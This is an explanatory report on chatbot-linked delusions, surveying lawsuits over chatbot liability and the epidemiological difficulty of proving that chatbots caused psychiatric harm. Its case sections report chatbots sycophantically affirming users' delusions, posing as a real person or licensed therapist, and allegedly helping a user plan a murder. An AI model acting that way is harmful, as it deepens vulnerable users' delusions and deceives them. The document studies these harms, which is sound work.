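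Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a ten-year-old girl died after TikTok recommended her a video of a dangerous challenge. The court held that the choice of video was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar claims based on it. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), the daughter of a man murdered by a white supremacist at a church in Charleston argued that Facebook's recommendations had radicalized the killer. A different court held that Section 230 protected Facebook, and added that she had not plausibly alleged that the recommendations caused the shooting.

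California's courts have tried to separate a platform's design from the content on it. The judge handling claims that social media harmed young people refused to treat the platforms as "products", but she let a negligence claim proceed because some of the plaintiffs' theories did not depend on what other users had posted (*Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike*, 2024). She later said that Section 230 does not apply as long as plaintiffs avoid blaming a company for "allowing that content to exist" (Mekelburg, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*). In November 2025 she sent three cases to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025).

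### Why a chatbot's reply is different

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information provided by someone else, such as a forum member's accusation against a neighbor. When a chatbot tells a user that his neighbor is watching him, the company's own software generated the sentence, and the law counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the Gonzalez hearing that AI which writes its own material would fall outside Section 230's protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said they don't think it covers generative AI. Neither opinion binds a court, and the question is still open. A company might argue that its chatbot only rearranges what other people wrote, or that the user supplied the story. This would be more convincing if the chatbot had quoted a forum post than if it had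 invented a plot involving the user's mother.

But if the reply is the company's own speech, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects it. This was the central issue in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, the maker's founders and Google that October. She alleges that the chatbots presented themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that this left Setzer unwilling to live outside their world, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025).

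Character Technologies compared the case to failed suits over music, films and video games. It also argued that product liability does not apply to services or ideas, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Futurism reported that she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

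Conway declined to find at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, which left the defendants free to argue the point again with more evidence. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group on Garcia's side, overstates the decision when it reads the ruling to mean that the output is not protected speech. The defendants never had to argue the point again, because the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

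Conway's distinction is harder to apply to a delusion. An app can check ages without changing what its characters say, but if ChatGPT harmed Soelberg, it did so by agreeing with him. His estate would call that sycophancy, a design defect, while OpenAI could call it the content of a conversation.

### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November (Batt and Dinçer, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025). One of the plaintiffs is Allan Brooks, whose case appears in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

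A California court began coordinating twelve product liability cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order puts the cases before one judge but does not decide who is right. Five of the eight cases in the request for coordination concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

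Other lawsuits focus on delusions. A man with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT deepened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. In a third, a woman says that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her. He allegedly used it to write false psychological reports on her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked, at least temporarily. An obsessive man could write letters before chatbots existed, but she argues that without ChatGPT he could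 not have produced so many official-looking documents so quickly.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged delusions and violence, among other harms (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Four more private plaintiffs sued the same day. In November 2026, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

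### Defect, foreseeability and cause

Even if neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects OpenAI, the plaintiffs have to prove their claims. They can try to show that ChatGPT's design was defective because OpenAI could have made it safer at a reasonable cost. The test by Nicholls and colleagues offers some support for this, since GPT-5.2 responded to a long delusional conversation far more safely than GPT-4o did. OpenAI could reply that it did not know how to build such a model when it released GPT-4o in 2024.

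For negligence, the harm must also have been foreseeable. Judge Richard Seeborg addressed this in April 2026, when he refused to pause the federal suit by Soelberg's estate until the state suit by his mother's estate had finished. He pointed out that what OpenAI knew about the risk of Soelberg hurting himself might differ from what it knew about the risk of him hurting her. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that a company could not have known will probably become harder to make in cases about delusions, because a company could plausibly have overlooked that risk in 2024 but hardly after the news stories of 2025.

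Finally, the plaintiff must prove causation, usually by showing that it is more likely than not. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only cause. It generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI is relying on this in the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had shown serious risk factors for several years before using it.

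An earlier illness does not automatically defeat a claim, because a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person is normally responsible for the full injury. If a user told ChatGPT about his bipolar disorder and described his delusions, his lawyers can argue that those messages gave clear warning of the danger, while OpenAI's lawyers can use them to argue that he was already falling ill.

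## How to tell whether a chatbot made the difference

A jury can read everything a man wrote to ChatGPT, but nobody has a record of what he would have done without it. Suppose a 22-year-old student talks to a chatbot until dawn every night in March and is in a psychiatric hospital by April. His parents find transcripts in which the chatbot agrees that his professors are watching him. At least five sequences of events could have produced those transcripts.

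### Five explanations for one breakdown

The student may have been likely to fall ill anyway, and people like him may use chatbots more than others do. Researchers faced the same problem, called selection, when they tried to separate what YouTube recommended from what its viewers already wanted. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites emerging evidence that people at elevated risk of psychosis are more prone to problematic use of digital media. Schizophrenia and related disorders also tend to develop in adolescence and early adulthood, when people use generative AI most. Even if chatbots were harmless, psychosis would be more common among users than non-users because users are younger.

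Or the illness may have come first. Psychosis often develops for weeks before anyone notices, and a student who can't sleep and feels watched has time and a reason to talk to a chatbot at four in the morning. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compares heavy chatbot use to a patient's habit of taking a lot of showers during manic episodes, which is an early sign of the mania and doesn't cause it.

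Substitution is harder to spot. Without a chatbot, the student might have taken his suspicion to a gangstalking forum and still been in hospital by April. In that case, judging by the transcripts, the chatbot strengthened his belief but made no difference to what happened to him.

Something else may have caused both the illness and the heavy chatbot use. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old freelancer who called the police from a hotel because he felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him over his work with AI. His delusions were all about AI, and he had been working with it for longer and longer hours while hardly sleeping. But he was also using cannabis and anabolic steroids, and he had a history of psychosis brought on by both. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who talked to a chatbot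 at length to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot presented his symptoms as a spiritual awakening. The drug may have both brought on his mania and given him the reason to talk to the chatbot.

Finally, the chatbot may have had a real effect. Taylor, the Michigan psychosis specialist, told University of Michigan Health that a chatbot could be a new kind of trigger for vulnerable people, like a breakup or the first use of a strong drug. A chatbot might also change an illness that was coming anyway, so that patients "got sick faster, or they got more sick", as Sarma puts it in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

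Lost sleep can be either a rival explanation or part of the harm. If exams kept the student awake and he talked to the chatbot because he was up anyway, the exams may be to blame. If the conversation kept him awake, lost sleep may be how the chatbot harmed him. Comparing only equally tired people would remove a rival explanation in the first case but hide a real effect in the second.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find if it were right |
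|---|---|
| Selection | Heavy and light users with the same earlier risk fall ill equally often |
| Early illness drives use | Sleep, mood or suspicion changes before chatbot use rises |
| Substitution | Cases linked to forums and videos fall as cases linked to chatbots rise, and the total stays level |
| Shared cause | The difference disappears among people with the same drug use and the same earlier loss of sleep |
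| Real effect | Among otherwise similar people, illness becomes more common after use rises, and less common after a company makes its chatbot less agreeable |

Several explanations can be true of the same person. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. The student might talk to the chatbot more because he is falling ill, and then get worse because of what it tells him.

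### What a relative risk would show

Epidemiologists usually begin with the relative risk, written RR, which is the rate of illness among users divided by the rate among non-users. If the whole difference is causal, the excess share of users' cases, meaning the proportion that would not have occurred without chatbots, is:

excess share = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

A relative risk (RR) of 1.2 means that users have 1.2 cases for every one they would have had anyway. The extra 0.2 is about 17% of the users' cases. At an RR of 2, the extra cases make up 50%. For this reason, some American courts have treated 2 as a threshold in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, where the plaintiff must show that the product more likely than not caused the illness.

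The table uses an invented city of two million adults, 30% of whom use chatbots heavily. Without chatbots, 500 adults in the city (25 in every 100,000) would have a first episode of psychosis each year.

| Relative risk | Cases among 600,000 users | Excess cases | Excess share of users' cases | Cases in the whole city | Rise in the city's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 150 | 0 | 0% | 500 | 0% |
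| 1.2 | 180 | 30 | 17% | 530 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 225 | 75 | 33% | 575 | 15% |
| 2.0 | 300 | 150 | 50% | 650 | 30% |

The 6% rise could easily go undetected in a register of the city's patients. Chatbots would have added only 30 cases, and chance alone would usually move the annual total by up to about 44 in either direction. A register for a large country would have enough cases to rule out chance, but researchers would still have to account for changes in drug use and in how doctors diagnose. The unexplained rise among Ontario's teenagers was ten times as large as the 6% rise from chatbots.

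The formula is also only as good as the assumption that the link is causal. Suppose that chatbots do nothing at all in the same city, but that 10% of adults are vulnerable and have a yearly risk of 160 in 100,000, while everyone else has a risk of 10 in 100,000. That again gives 500 cases. Now suppose that 60% of the vulnerable adults are heavy users, compared with about 27% of the others:

heavy users: 240 cases among 600,000 people = 40 per 100,000

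non-users: 260 cases among 1,400,000 people ≈ 18.6 per 100,000

RR = 40 ÷ 18.6 ≈ 2.15

Researchers using the formula would attribute 54% of the users' cases to chatbots, even though chatbots had caused none. If they could tell who was vulnerable before anyone fell ill, they could avoid this mistake by comparing vulnerable users with vulnerable non-users, because the risk would be the same in both groups.

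### Illnesses that come sooner or last longer

Even a correct relative risk can understate the effect of chatbots, because the excess share counts only extra cases. Suppose that 100 people in a town would become psychotic each year even without chatbots, and that chatbots bring each illness forward by a year. In the first year the hospital sees 200 new patients, the 100 due that year and the 100 due the next. After that it sees 100 a year again. A researcher who started counting in the second year would find no excess, although every patient had become ill a year earlier because of a chatbot.

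Case counts also don't measure severity. A man whose episode lasts three months instead of three weeks still counts as one case. If he already had a diagnosis, a study of first episodes would exclude him.

The excess is also a net figure, because chatbots might prevent some episodes by persuading frightened users to see a doctor early. If chatbots caused 40 episodes and prevented 10, the excess would be 30. So if the link is causal and the relative risk is right, the excess share is a lower limit on how often a chatbot caused, hastened or worsened a user's illness.

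### The cases after GPT-4o

When Au Yeung and colleagues reviewed the evidence in August 2026, it consisted of media reports, case reports and preliminary observational data. They noted that nobody had good figures on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm, which are needed to calculate a relative risk. Some researchers have therefore looked for clues in the timing of cases.

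According to Psychiatric News, 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers linked this to the model's sycophancy. The records cover about 17 months before the release and 23 months after, so at a steady rate we would expect about 16 of the 28 cases after the release.

But far more people were using chatbots by then. ChatGPT launched in November 2022. It had 700 million users by July 2025, according to *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, and 900 million a week by early 2026, according to Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. A straight line from zero to 900 million passes close to the July 2025 figure, so it is a reasonable approximation of the growth. If the risk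 per user never changed, cases would accumulate in proportion to the area under that line:

share of cases before the release = (17 ÷ 40)² ≈ 0.18

expected cases after the release = 28 × 0.82 ≈ 23

Growth in use is therefore enough to explain the 24 cases, but GPT-4o may still have raised the risk. If its release had doubled the risk per user, the same calculation would give about 25 cases, and 28 patients are far too few to distinguish 23 from 25.

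The calculation also applies worldwide figures to one hospital in Tennessee and treats all users alike. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) cites an OpenAI paper that classified only about 1.9% of chats as emotional engagement. If the number of people having intense conversations grew faster than the number of users, growth in use would explain even more of the cases. But GPT-4o itself might have caused those conversations.

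May 2024 might be the wrong date to test, since few people reported delusions associated with GPT-4o until about a year later. Morrin and colleagues analyzed 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project had collected through its website. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

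Morrin and colleagues caution that the cluster may only reflect growing use. However, use kept growing after September, so growth alone would predict a continued rise rather than a cluster. The timing of the reporting form is a better alternative explanation. The group opened the form in August 2025, and the researchers took reports from it up to early February 2026. People tend to report recent events, and someone who fell ill in December had little time to recover, find the group and fill in a form.

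### The woman who looked for her brother

According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard has urged clinicians to publish detailed cases because, unlike journalists, they can examine the patient. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, a 26-year-old medical professional treated at UCSF and referred to as Ms. A. She had no history of psychosis or mania, but she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had worked with language models and understood how they operate.

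A woman began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

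Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast, with the delusion that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and gave her antipsychotics. The delusions disappeared, and she left after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred after Batman's butler. Three months later she relapsed and spent three more days in hospital.

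| | First episode | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant and antidepressant | Taking both | Taking both again |
| Antipsychotic | Not taking one | Her psychiatrist had stopped it |
| Chatbot use | Immersive, with GPT-4o | Extensive, with GPT-5 |
| Encouragement from the chatbot | Repeated | Largely absent |

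Her illness went away when she stopped using the chatbot and came back when she started again, but her sleep and medication changed at the same times, so the relapse doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. Stimulants can bring on psychosis, antidepressants can set off mania in people prone to it, and her doctors suspected bipolar disorder. She also described a lifelong tendency to magical thinking.

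The main difference between the episodes is that she found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. This suggests that lost sleep and medication could have been enough to cause them. But a second episode may take less to trigger than a first, and she relapsed into a belief she had developed with GPT-4o's help.

Pierre and colleagues say the relapse supports the view that a chatbot's role may be "more coincidental than causal", but they also conclude from the logs that ChatGPT clearly helped her first delusions to form. Both could be true if lack of sleep and the drugs made her ill, while the conversation determined what she came to believe and how quickly.

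### What the clinicians disagree about

Østergaard suggested in 2023, before the wave of news stories, that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He told Aarhus University that chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating delusions. He thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This position doesn't require proof that chatbots make healthy people ill. Being careful does a patient little harm, but a chatbot that reinforces a weakening delusion could set them back months. However, the Danish researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *AI and mental health* that their patients might have got worse anyway, which weakens his position.

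Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and other researchers proposed the amplification spiral. They write in their paper that chatbots "may actively reinforce and elaborate false beliefs" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*). A chatbot that did this would be doing more than supplying the content of a delusion.

The 185 reports offer some support for this. The raters found delusions in 102 of them, of which 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 involved persecutory ones, although persecutory delusions are usually the most common kind in psychosis. A flattering chatbot could well produce this reversal, but so could mania, which makes people grandiose, talkative and wakeful. People who fear surveillance may also avoid both chatbots and online forms, which would make persecutory delusions rarer in the reports. Even if chatbots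 did make the delusions grander, some of the patients might have had a different delusion without a chatbot.

John Torous reasons that a dangerous new cause of psychosis should have brought a wave of patients to his clinic, and none came. He also distrusts stories that leave out a patient's medical history, which can easily happen. In the Human Line Project's reports, 55% of people who reported harm to themselves mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of the reports by relatives and others. The questionnaire for relatives didn't ask about diagnoses.

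Torous told the Harvard Gazette that even when a chatbot seems to have been the catalyst, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. But if the chatbot was the reason they stayed up, it could have caused harm that way. Torous also co-wrote a 2026 letter that, according to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, warns that chatbots may replace human company and reinforce psychotic beliefs that people already hold.

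Scott Alexander thinks there must be millions of people like his relative with the quantum theory of evolution. In *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he argues that chatbots "can bring latent crackpottery into the open", partly by providing a companion that always agrees. Relatives may then notice a person's theory for the first time and blame the chatbot for it. This would explain why so many cases seem to come from nowhere. But the explanation is hard to refute, because a determined investigator could find an odd idea in nearly anyone's past.

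Alexander thinks some of the harm is real. He suggests that some people end up much more eccentric than they otherwise would, and that a few become psychotic through a feedback loop. For example, a man who believes he is the Messiah is too excited to sleep, and the lack of sleep muddles his thinking and makes him more deluded. In someone prone to mania, a small push from a chatbot could start that loop, just as a work deadline could.

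These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Torous mostly discusses what starts an illness and Østergaard what worsens one. The brainwashing dispute was similar, with one side discussing why people joined cults and the other why they stayed. But the positions lead to different predictions. If Torous is right, healthy people who use chatbots heavily should have almost the same risk of becoming ill as those who don't. If Østergaard and Morrin are right, patients who already have delusions should stay ill longer with an agreeable chatbot than with one that challenges them. If Alexander is right, many people with a seemingly new theory should have old notebooks or emails about it, and the number of visible eccentrics should rise much faster than the number of psychotic patients.

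### Studies that could decide

A cohort study would recruit people before they fell ill, measure their chatbot use, sleep, drug use and family history, and follow them for years. It would have to be very large to detect a small increase in risk. If 30% of people are heavy users, an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.2 requires roughly 1,000 new cases. At the average rate of psychosis, that means following about four million people for a year. Detecting a relative risk of 2 would require only about 65 cases, or 200,000 people.

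Researchers could reduce these numbers by following people who already have early warning signs. If 15% (an invented figure) of them became psychotic during the study, 7,000 people would supply at least 1,000 cases. But the result would apply only to vulnerable people, so it could be a better test of Østergaard's view than of Torous's.

National registers don't record chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that clinicians take a "technological history", asking patients about night-time use, attachment to the chatbot and what happens when they stop using it. If clinics asked every new patient these questions, and researchers asked similar people who were well, the researchers could estimate a relative risk without following millions of people. They could also compare each patient's use in the month before the first symptoms with the same patient's use a year earlier. Genes and childhood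 couldn't explain a difference, because they don't change between those dates, but early illness still could.

Au Yeung and colleagues also suggest extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Such a scheme could quickly reveal a new kind of harm but, like the Human Line Project's list, couldn't show how common that harm is.

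Changes to a model offer a better test of cause. Whether people received OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o didn't depend on whether they were falling ill, so selection could hardly explain a sudden rise in cases among existing users. Researchers could check whether cases rose after the update, fell after OpenAI withdrew it, and changed again when GPT-5 arrived in August. Users of other companies' chatbots could serve as a comparison. But OpenAI introduced a new memory feature the same month, and people who fall ill may take weeks to see a doctor, so the test would need exact dates and many cases.

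OpenAI could run a much stronger test by giving a less sycophantic model to a random ten million users a few weeks before everyone else and comparing them with another random ten million. It has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so we would expect about 7,000 people with such signs in each group. A 5% difference would be 350 people, about three times the difference that chance typically produces. But users might stop confiding in a chatbot that disagreed with them, so the company would also need to learn, with their consent, how some of them were doing offline.

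At least one relevant study is under way. Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chatbot logs and will compare the logs with what it knows about the patients' mental health, according to UCSF Magazine. López González says the project is a collaboration with Stanford and will also use treatment records. A study of patients alone can't show how much more often users fall ill than non-users. But chat logs are usually dated, so this one may show whether patients' all-night chatbot conversations began before or after their first symptoms.
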